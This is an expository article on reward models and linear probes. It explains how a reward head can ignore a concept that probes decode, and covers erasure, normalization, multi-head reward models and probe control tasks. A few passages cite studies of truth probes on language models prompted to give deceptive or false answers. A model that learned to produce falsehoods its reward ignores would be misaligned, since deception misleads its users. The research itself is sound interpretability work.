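# When linear probes find a concept that the reward head ignores

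## Reward models, hidden states and linear probes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. AI developers train chatbots against that number because paying people to judge every response during training would be too expensive. A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per input. Researchers fit it to a network's internal activations to find out whether those activations predict some concept, such as "this answer is false".

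A linear probe trained on a reward model's activations can separate false answers from true ones even when the false answers get no lower reward. Explaining how this could happen, or determining whether it has happened in a given model, requires some understanding of reward models, hidden states and linear probes.

### From language model to reward model

A reward model starts life as a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The last layer of such a network turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers remove that layer and attach a much smaller one. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The recipe has hardly changed: *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar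 Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) also swaps the word-prediction layer for a head with random starting weights and a single output. This reward head is a linear function:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the final hidden state, the network's vector of activations at the last token after all its layers have run. The head consists of the weight vector w and the constant b. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model in which h has 4,096 coordinates. Its head therefore has 4,096 weights, on top of a network with about eight billion.

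The training data are comparisons. Human labelers see several responses to one prompt (between four and nine, for InstructGPT) and rank them, which yields pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, sets the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

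loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on this difference, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. This allowed OpenAI to shift InstructGPT's rewards so that the labelers' own sample answers had an average reward of zero. The loss reflects which response the labeler preferred, but it has no term for truth or any other reason behind the choice.

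Substituting the head's formula into the loss cancels b and leaves σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)). This is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, so the reward head is closely related to the probes described below. The main difference from a probe is that reward training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, so h changes along with w.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two ways developers use the score. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average of the score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have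 drifted from those of the model it started as. Both methods take only the score from the reward model, so if the hidden state encodes that an answer is false but the score does not reflect it, neither method penalizes the answer for being false.

*RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which have the linear head just described, and generative ones, which write out a verdict in words. Generative models have no reward head, so the question of what the head ignores applies only to discriminative models.

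### The residual stream and the final normalization

The vector h is built up by addition. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In each layer, an attention step then brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers. In the 32-layer Skywork model, the final residual stream at the last token is the sum of 65 vectors: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. A hidden state at an earlier layer is the sum up to that layer.

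The last token is the natural place for the reward head because language models of this type process text from left to right, so only the last position can attend to the whole prompt and response.

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large models add layer outputs in the same way. This helps explain why a probe can find a concept that the reward head ignores. An early layer may compute something that helps predict words, and the result can remain in the final hidden state after the word-prediction layer is removed. The hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the reward head returns one number, so there is plenty of room for information the head doesn't use.

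The sum records exactly what each layer contributed on one run, but it does not predict what would happen if somebody changed a contribution. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, gives the example of adding a vector v to the stream partway through the network. Every later layer then receives a different input and computes a different output, so the final state does not simply shift by v. The note attributes this mostly to the nonlinear functions inside the MLPs and to normalization.

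The model applies one such normalization to the finished sum before the head. In models of the Llama family, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling the sum therefore does not change the score, and adding a large component in one direction shrinks all the others. The h in the reward formula is the normalized vector, and the score is a linear function of it. Very little of the computation before this step is linear.

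### Training and scoring a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to examine what information is available at each layer of a network. A researcher collects labeled texts, such as answers marked true or false, runs them through the network, and saves the hidden state h at one layer and one token position. Keeping the network's weights frozen, the researcher then fits a direction p and a threshold c so that p · h + c is positive for one class and negative for the other, and tests the probe on held-out examples. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) fits on 80% of its true and false statements and tests on the remaining 20%.

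Two methods for finding p are common. Logistic regression models the probability of the label as σ(p · h + c) and chooses p and c to maximize the probability of the observed labels. The other method subtracts the mean hidden state of the false answers from the mean hidden state of the true answers, which requires no optimization.

p = (mean of h over true answers) − (mean of h over false answers)

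*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this difference of class means to the study of truth in language models, calling it mass-mean probing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models. They take the hidden state just before the head, at the last real token, and scale p to length one.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different probe directions. Logistic regression puts weight on any coordinate that improves classification, including one that does not vary with truth but helps cancel noise in another that does. The difference of means uses only the average of each class, so it gives such a coordinate no weight. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression was among the most accurate probes, while the difference of means was only reasonably accurate. *The Geometry of Truth* nonetheless judged the difference of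 means better at identifying the truth direction. So the most accurate probe need not point along the direction in which the concept varies, let alone one that affects the network's output.

Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test examples they label correctly, but accuracy means little without a baseline. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) froze a range of reward models and trained a one-layer classifier on the final hidden state for each of six qualities, including correctness. The probe reached 74.5% on correctness for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, against 62.5% for an ordinary chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. But a much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 74.5%, and five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Identical scores would be expected if some of the probes had given every response the more common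 label. A probe can also do well by memorizing which words go with which label, so researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random but consistent.

The other common score, AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports truth probes that scored near 0 on deceptive answers when fitted only on honest contexts, and 1.000 when fitted on both honest and deceptive contexts.

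### "Decodable" and "used"

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Italy?" and a reward model scores two responses, "Rome" and "Milan". A probe on the final hidden state gives "Rome" a 97% probability of being true and "Milan" 4%, but the reward head gives both 1.8. These numbers are invented, but real reward models can also fail to score correct answers above incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, with correct and incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems, each a little under 200 words long. It picked the correct solution no more often than chance. This result doesn't show whether the model's hidden state separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, but a probe could test that.

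AUROC can compare the probe and the reward directly, because both give scores that can be used to rank answers. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small language models, uses AUROC to measure how well its reward signals predict whether the final answer is correct. If the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and the reward 0.5, the probe would rank true answers above false ones almost every time, while the reward would do no better than chance. This would still not show that the reward ignores truth, because the model might add points for truth in geography and subtract them in medicine, with the two effects cancelling on average.

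The opposite inference is no safer, because a difference in reward can have more than one cause. In an example from Huo and colleagues, RM-Mistral-7B scores an accurate answer about mitochondria 1.23 and an inaccurate one −0.92, but the inaccurate answer is also wordier, so we can't tell from the scores which fault lowered its reward. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) has an example with the same problem. The answer "Rome" earns a higher reward than "Rome, also known as The City of Love", which adds a false nickname. But the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", also lowers the score at first, although the score then partly recovers.

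There are three distinct claims about information in a hidden state. The weakest is that the information is *present*, meaning that some function of the state, however complicated, would recover it. This is easy to satisfy. For example, the states for "Rome" and "Milan" are almost certainly different vectors, and a big enough lookup table could sort them.

Calling information *linearly readable* is a stronger claim than calling it present. Take a hidden state with two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and let the concept be "the two coordinates agree". The concept is fully present, because the product of the coordinates gives it. But if all four combinations are equally common, the two classes have the same mean, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right. Something similar seems to happen in real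 networks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each layer to recover the input token from its hidden state. The probes did badly through roughly the middle half of the network and then partly recovered. Later layers compute only from earlier hidden states, so the middle layers must still have carried the token's identity, though perhaps partly at other positions.

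A concept is *decodable* when a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the hidden state better than a stated baseline does. The kind of probe and the baseline both matter, as the two-coordinate case and the repeated 90.9% show.

The third claim is that the output depends on the information. A concept is *used* when changing it in the representation, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Probe accuracy cannot establish this, because fitting a probe changes nothing inside the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this argument early, in *Amnesic Probing*, and proposed erasing the concept from the hidden state to see whether the model's behavior changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) presents the gap between decodability and reliance as widely accepted.

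Experiments on language models support this, though the gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses is often partial. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could often recover from Qwen3 14B which broader category a word belongs to, but edits along the directions it found only weakly changed the words the model predicted. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, told the model to answer factual questions falsely, and split its hidden state into thousands of learned features. Deleting features that carried weight in the probe and also strongly influenced the answer flipped 13 to 27% of the model's True/False outputs. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of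 the data and tested on the other, deleting the first group flipped 12.2% and deleting the probe-only group flipped 8.5%. This suggests that the model made some use of the features that mattered mainly to the probe, but less than it made of the others.

How hard it is to test whether a reward model uses a concept depends on the layer. A change to a hidden state in the middle of the network passes through every remaining layer, so the only way to learn its effect on the score is to run the model. Only the linear reward head comes after the final hidden state, so the effect of a change there can be calculated from the head's weights.

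## How a linear reward head can ignore an encoded concept

The reward is r = w · h + b, where h is the final hidden state, so adding a vector u to h changes the reward by w · u. If u is perpendicular to w, that product is zero and the reward does not change, however long u is.

In d dimensions, the vectors at right angles to w form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions, called the null space of the head. The Skywork model's final hidden state can therefore move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. A probe has its own weight vector, which can point in any of these directions.

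In a two-coordinate version of the "Rome" and "Milan" example, the head has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the final hidden state is (1.8, 1) for "Rome" and (1.8, −1) for "Milan". The head scores both answers 1.8, while a probe with direction (0, 1) gives 1 and −1 and so separates them perfectly. A linear head with w = (1, 0.5) and the same b would also separate them, scoring "Rome" 2.3 and "Milan" 1.3.

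The word-prediction layer that developers remove has a much smaller null space, because it has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 coordinates and 50,257 tokens, and found only about a dozen directions that had almost no effect on any token's score. A layer that scores a few possible answers has a null space smaller than the reward head's but larger than the word-prediction layer's. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) studies models that pick an emotion from a short list, where only three independent directions can change the options' scores relative to one another. Information about the emotion can also lie outside those directions, where it cannot directly change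 the choice.

Trained networks sometimes hold information along directions that their output layer does not use. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the Pythia language models through pretraining and tested whether they matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could read the subject's number from the hidden state before the model's output reflected it. To choose between the two answers, the output layer uses only the difference between its weight rows for them, and early in training that difference did not line up with the direction that separated singular from plural. In another test, applying Pythia-1B's final output layer to unchanged hidden states from step 1,000 of training raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925.

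### Removing a direction at the last layer

Let v be a vector of length one that stands for a concept. The component of h along v is (v · h)v, and subtracting it gives h′ = h − (v · h)v. The new reward is

r′ = w · h − (v · h)(w · v) + b = r − (w · v)(v · h)

so removing v changes the reward by exactly −(w · v)(v · h). If w · v is 0.3 and v · h is 2, the reward falls by 0.6. The factor w · v is the same for every answer and measures how strongly the head responds to v. The factor v · h measures how much of v this answer's hidden state contains.

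Removing v can change the ranking of answers only if it changes their rewards by different amounts. If w · v were 0.3 and v · h were 2 for every answer, removing v would lower every reward by 0.6 and leave the rankings the same. For a pair of answers with hidden states h⁺ and h⁻, removing v changes the gap in reward by −(w · v)(v · (h⁺ − h⁻)).

The effects of other interventions at this layer also depend on w · v. Adding αv to the hidden state changes the reward by α(w · v), and replacing the component along v with the one from another answer changes it by w · v times the difference between the two components. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) considered seven measures of how much a model relies on a direction, including deletion, swapping, added noise and several based on gradients. They proved that for a linear output,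 all seven are zero exactly when w · v = 0, provided that v · h varies across inputs.

Fein and colleagues used this kind of erasure to remove biases from reward models. They subtracted α(p · h)p from the final hidden state h, where p is their difference-of-means direction and α is 1 in nearly all of their experiments. To remove several directions at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to one another so that the changes in reward add up. For a linear head and α = 1, the procedure is equivalent to replacing the head's weights w with w − (w · p)p, which requires no change to h or the network that computes it.

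The formula is exact for any v, but it does not help choose a v that represents the concept. An obvious candidate is the weight vector of a good probe.

### Why the angle between probe and head misleads

The cosine between a truth probe's direction and w is an unreliable test of whether the head ignores truth. It can be close to zero when the reward depends on truth and far from zero when it doesn't, as a two-dimensional example shows.

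Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the reward is just the first coordinate. Within the true answers, and within the false ones, each coordinate has variance 1 and the two coordinates have correlation 0.8. Let Δ be the difference of class means, true minus false. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the optimal linear probe points along Σ⁻¹Δ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the probe lines up with the difference of means when the covariance is spherical, meaning equal variance in every direction. With a correlation of 0.8 it is not spherical, and the optimal probe points along

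(Δ₁ − 0.8Δ₂, Δ₂ − 0.8Δ₁)

Suppose first that Δ = (0.8, 1). The probe's direction is then (0, 0.36), or (0, 1) after rescaling, which is orthogonal to w. But the average reward of true answers is 0.8 higher than that of false ones, and a random true answer outscores a random false one about 71% of the time. The probe puts no weight on the first coordinate because it adds no information about truth once the second is known. Within each class, answers that are 1 higher on the second coordinate are on average 0.8 higher on the first, and the class means differ by the same amounts.

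Now let Δ = (0, 1). The probe points along (−0.8, 1), which has a cosine of about −0.62 with w. True and false answers have the same reward distribution, even though the negative cosine makes it look as if the head penalizes truth. The probe uses the first coordinate only to cancel noise in the second. It labels about 80% of answers correctly, compared with 69% for the probe when Δ = (0.8, 1).

| | Δ = (0.8, 1) | Δ = (0, 1) |
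|---|---|---|
| Direction of the optimal probe | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 1) |
| Cosine between probe and w | 0 | −0.62 |
| Mean reward of true answers minus that of false answers | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same gap after projecting out the probe direction | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| The same gap after projecting out Δ | 0 | 0 |

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used classifiers to read brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of equal size, although the second records no brain signal. They call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the recordings change with the signal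 a pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that correlated noise in neural networks similarly turns a trained classifier away from the direction in which a concept varies.

### What "used" means in the two cases

Suppose the true and false answers differ on average only in their truth. Then changing an answer from false to true, with everything else held fixed, moves its hidden state by Δ and changes its reward by w · Δ. So the reward depends on truth when Δ = (0.8, 1) but not when Δ = (0, 1). Fel and colleagues reach the same condition for a general linear output, and point out that w · Δ can take any value even when the output is orthogonal to the probe.

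The table shows that projecting out the probe direction and projecting out Δ can lead to opposite conclusions. When Δ = (0.8, 1), projecting out the probe direction deletes the second coordinate, which the head doesn't use. Every score stays the same, so a researcher might conclude that the reward doesn't use truth. Projecting out Δ instead removes the entire 0.8 score gap between true and false answers. When Δ = (0, 1), projecting out the probe direction changes the scores and creates a gap of 0.49 in favor of true answers. A researcher who took any change in the score as evidence of use would conclude that the reward uses truth. Projecting out Δ leaves every score unchanged.

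The methods give different results because they remove different components of the representation. A probe direction detects the concept well, but after it is removed, the two classes can still have different means and a fresh probe can find the difference, as in both columns of the table. Projecting out Δ makes the means equal, so a linear probe can no longer detect the concept. LEACE, an erasure method that combines the two directions, also makes the means equal, though it can change individual scores by different amounts.

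An experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that this matters outside toy examples. They trained classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds using hidden states from DINOv2, a frozen image model. In the training images, every landbird stood on land and every waterbird stood in a water scene, so a classifier could succeed by looking at the background. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty that pushes w · v toward zero, where v is meant to be the background direction. They then tested all four combinations of bird and background. When v was the direction of the optimal linear probe, a linear classifier got only about 61% right on its worst combination. When v was the difference of means, as in their main runs, it got more than 95%. With its weights pushed away from the probe direction, the classifier could evidently still use the background in many other ways.

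If true answers also tend to be better written, the difference of means Δ mixes truth with style, and w · Δ could come entirely from style. Fel and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds. The equivalent for a reward model would be pairs of answers that differ in one fact and are otherwise as similar as possible.

This test is also less informative than its algebra might suggest, because w · Δ is just the average reward of the true answers minus that of the false ones, which a researcher can calculate without the hidden states. Projecting out Δ at the last layer always removes exactly this gap. The erasure is therefore good evidence that the reward uses truth only if the true and false answers are well matched. The hidden states are needed to show whether truth was decodable when the gap is zero.

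The score can depend on the concept even when the gap is zero. In the earlier example, the concept was whether two coordinates, each +1 or −1, agree, and Δ was zero. With w = (1, 1), the score is 2 or −2 when they agree and 0 when they disagree.

### Normalization can rescale the score

So far h has been the hidden state after the final normalization. Let s be the residual stream just before it. In models of the Llama family, the reward in terms of s is

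r = (w̃ · s) / rms(s) + b

where rms(s) is the root mean square of s, and w̃ is w with the normalization's learned constants multiplied in. Adding a vector u with w̃ · u = 0 leaves the numerator alone, but it usually changes the denominator. A direction that the head doesn't read can therefore still change the score.

Suppose b = 0 and some layer adds such a u to the residual stream whenever an answer is false. If u is as long as s and perpendicular to it, the total is √2 times as long as s, and the rescaling shrinks the score to about 71% of what it was. A false answer that would have scored 4 now scores 2.8, and one that would have scored −4 now scores −2.8. Falsehood therefore lowers positive scores and raises negative ones. It can also change a ranking, since a false answer that would have scored 3 now scores 2.1 and falls below a true answer at 2.5.

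Language models use this effect. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that write almost entirely into directions the output layer barely reads. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, then repeated the test with the normalization's scale held constant. The two results differed substantially for the six neurons they had singled out, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the six, only a small part of the effect remained when the scale was constant. These neurons mostly change how confident the model is, and seldom which token it ranks first. The researchers found similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B and several other models.

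*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in Gemma 2 2B, which uses the same kind of normalization as Llama. Erasing certain directions that lie largely in the output layer's near-null space shifted the model's confidence much more than erasing random ones did. One direction had an especially large effect, and freezing the normalization's scale removed most of it. Other directions in the same space had a negligible effect, so lying in that space doesn't imply that a direction regulates confidence.

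Both experiments were on language models, and the consequences could be worse for a reward model. When a language model chooses the next token, normalization divides all the candidates' scores by the same number, so their order stays much the same. A reward model processes each answer separately, so each answer has its own divisor. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf treats the final normalization as absorbed into w. The learned constants can be absorbed exactly, but the divisor can't because it varies from answer to answer.

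The last-layer formula is still exact for edits to h. After an edit to s, a researcher has to recompute the normalization, and can rerun the test with the old divisor to see how much of the change comes from rescaling.

### Reward models with several heads

Some reward models have more than one linear output. The best-known example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, removed its head and froze the rest. They then fitted 19 linear outputs on the final hidden state to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. These outputs are effectively linear probes, and the researchers fitted them on a CPU with a standard regression package.

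A small neural network called a gate combines the 19 outputs into one score. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to one. This lets safety count for more when the prompt invites a dangerous answer, and correctness for more when it is a math problem. Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each. The final score is

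R = Σ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity)

where rᵢ is the i-th output, gᵢ(x) is its weight for the prompt x, and λᵢ is the size of the correction.

For any one prompt the gate's weights are constants, so the score is again a linear function of the final hidden state and ignores d − 1 independent directions, but those directions change with the prompt. Suppose the correctness output responds to a truth direction v with w · v = 0.5, the safety output does not respond to it, and the other outputs get no weight. If the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.9 for a history question and 0.05 for a question about explosives, the score's response to v falls from 0.45 to 0.025. Only directions that none of the 19 outputs respond to are ignored for every prompt, and with 4,096 coordinates there are at least 4,077 independent directions of that kind.

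The gate gives information in the prompt a second way to affect the score. If the prompt's hidden state encodes that the question is about medicine, the gate may use that information even if none of the 19 outputs does, and erasing it from the final hidden state would not reveal the effect. The truth of the answer cannot affect the score through the gate, because the prompt's hidden state is complete before the answer begins.

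The verbosity correction is a practical case where a probe's angle is misleading. Wang and colleagues subtracted a positive multiple of the verbosity weights, choosing each λᵢ so that the corrected output would have zero rank correlation with the verbosity output on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. The corrected weights need not be orthogonal to the verbosity weights, just as the reward was unrelated to truth when Δ = (0, 1) even though its weights were not orthogonal to the truth probe.

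So there is no single vector w to compare a concept with. For overall analyses, Nadaf uses the average of the 19 weight vectors, which corresponds to a gate that weights all the outputs equally. A concept can have a small cosine with this average and still strongly affect the reward for some prompts.

ArmoRM also provides some of the more direct evidence that an ordinary reward head can leave useful information unused. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the original Bradley-Terry model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. On the reasoning questions, the score rose from 86.4 to 97.3. Both models used the same network to compute the hidden states, so those states must have contained information about quality that the original head did not turn into correct rankings. We can't say how much of that information a linear head could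 have extracted from the final hidden state, because ArmoRM's gate is nonlinear and also uses the prompt's hidden state.

### Use before the last layer

The head may also ignore a concept that earlier layers have already used to change the score. Suppose layer 10 writes +1 into a truth coordinate for true answers and −1 for false ones. An MLP in layer 20 reads that coordinate and adds half of it to a quality coordinate, which is the only one the head reads. True answers then score 1 point higher than false ones. The truth coordinate remains in the final hidden state, where a probe can read it.

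Erasing the truth coordinate from the final hidden state doesn't change the score, because the head gives that coordinate zero weight, but erasing it at layer 15 removes the whole reward gap between true and false answers. The difference of means at the last layer would reveal this dependence, because by then true and false answers also differ in the quality coordinate. It might miss the dependence if layer 20 used truth in a more complicated way, for example to set how much politeness affects the score. Politeness could then raise the reward for true answers and lower it for false ones, with no difference in average reward.

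Real reward models show a similar mismatch between how much a component contributes directly to the score and how much the score depends on it. For one pair of responses, Nadaf measured how much each attention step and MLP in the Skywork model contributed directly to the reward gap by taking the inner product of its output with w. The last MLP contributed the most, 5.60 points. He then swapped each component's output between the two responses and ran the rest of the network. Swapping the last MLP's output changed the reward very little, while swapping the first MLP's changed it by 30.31 points.

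Swapping the first MLP's output disturbs nearly everything the network computes afterwards, so a large effect is unsurprising and doesn't show which concepts the early layers supply. To find out whether truth in particular matters, a researcher has to remove truth alone from a middle layer.

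## What probe accuracy shows, and what control tasks add

Before removing truth from a layer, a researcher needs to know that the layer encodes it. A high probe score is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the probe itself can learn to fit the labels. A linear probe on the Skywork model's final hidden state has 4,096 weights and a threshold, which is enough to separate any 4,097 hidden states perfectly, whatever their labels, unless the states all lie on one hyperplane. High training accuracy on a few thousand examples is therefore almost no evidence that the layer encodes truth.

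Held-out examples solve this problem only if they are really new. Suppose "Rome" is given as the answer to several questions and is usually correct, and some of those questions are in the training set and others in the test set. A probe can learn to label "Rome" as true and score well on the test set, even if the hidden state encodes only which city the answer names.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

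Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads a word's hidden state and labels the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, matching the frequencies of the real tags. If "cat" is assigned "adverb", it carries that tag in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and tested it on held-out sentences.

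Nothing about English connects a word to its random tag. A probe can get the tag right only by recognizing the word and remembering what tag it had in training, so the best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes in the table have one layer of nonlinear units between the hidden state and the output.

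| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it also learns nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe also memorizes many of the random tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

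Selectivity doesn't always determine which probe to use. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that a researcher might still prefer the multilayer probe, because the simpler one seemed unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

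A control task for truth needs something that recurs across examples. In a set of questions about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and check whether a probe predicts those labels on new questions about the same cities. If every answer in the data is unique, random labels can't generalize to new questions. Held-out control accuracy will then be near chance for any probe, so selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

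Probe accuracy also depends on how researchers split the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed hidden states from a model's written reasoning. They kept all the states for a question on the same side of the split because states from one piece of reasoning closely resemble one another. They also ran control tasks.

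### Where the random labels come from

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. If only the probe learned the task, its accuracy should be the same on both. Instead, a linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.75% on the trained model to 35.76% on the reset one, and a multilayer probe's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. The trained network evidently made it easier for the probes to identify each word, which they had to do to apply the random labels.

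The assumption can reverse a comparison between probes. Li and colleagues also probed GPT-2 by tuning a set of vectors placed in front of the text until the frozen model produced the right tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on trained GPT-2 because it learned 74.48% of the random tags. On the reset network, it barely did better than always guessing the most common tag, for both random and real tags. Both ordinary probes learned a good deal on that network, so the tuned vectors ranked best on this second test.

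Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful or that the hidden state preserves word identity well. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers fits the second explanation. The second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

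Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already made a more radical objection. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

which is the number of bits by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. A network computes its hidden states from the text, and by a standard theorem (the data-processing inequality) no computation can add information about T that the text lacked. If every text also gets its own distinct hidden states, nothing is lost either, so the representation and the text contain exactly the same amount.

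The result sounds odd when applied to truth. Theex­ample "The capital of Italy is Milan" is false, and its text alone determines that, so in this sense it contains complete information about its own falsehood. A reader who knows no geography can't extract that information, but mutual information doesn't depend on what readers know. A reward model with random weights would preserve the information as well as a trained one, as long as different texts got different hidden states.

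On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. The average loss of any probe, in bits, is at least H(T | R), so the best probe gives the tightest estimate and researchers should use the most powerful one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to choosing probes for high selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favors probes that memorize badly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

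Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues exposed a difficulty with their approach. They trained deep probes on BERT, another language model, in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five languages. In Turkish its estimate was lower, by about 4% of the total uncertainty in the tags. The theory rules out a lower value, but the probes were trained on limited data and fell short of the bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, and left measuring it to others.

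I think this objection is correct about mutual information and shows why mutual information is the wrong measure here.

 What matters for a reward model is whether a limited reader, such as a linear head, could get at the concept.

### Measuring how hard a concept is to read

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort by treating a probe as a tool for compression. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5, where the probe is only guessing between two labels, takes a full bit. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the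 total has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

One method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending the weights by having the sender and receiver train identical probes. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without compression, both train the probe on that batch, and the sender uses the trained probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue.

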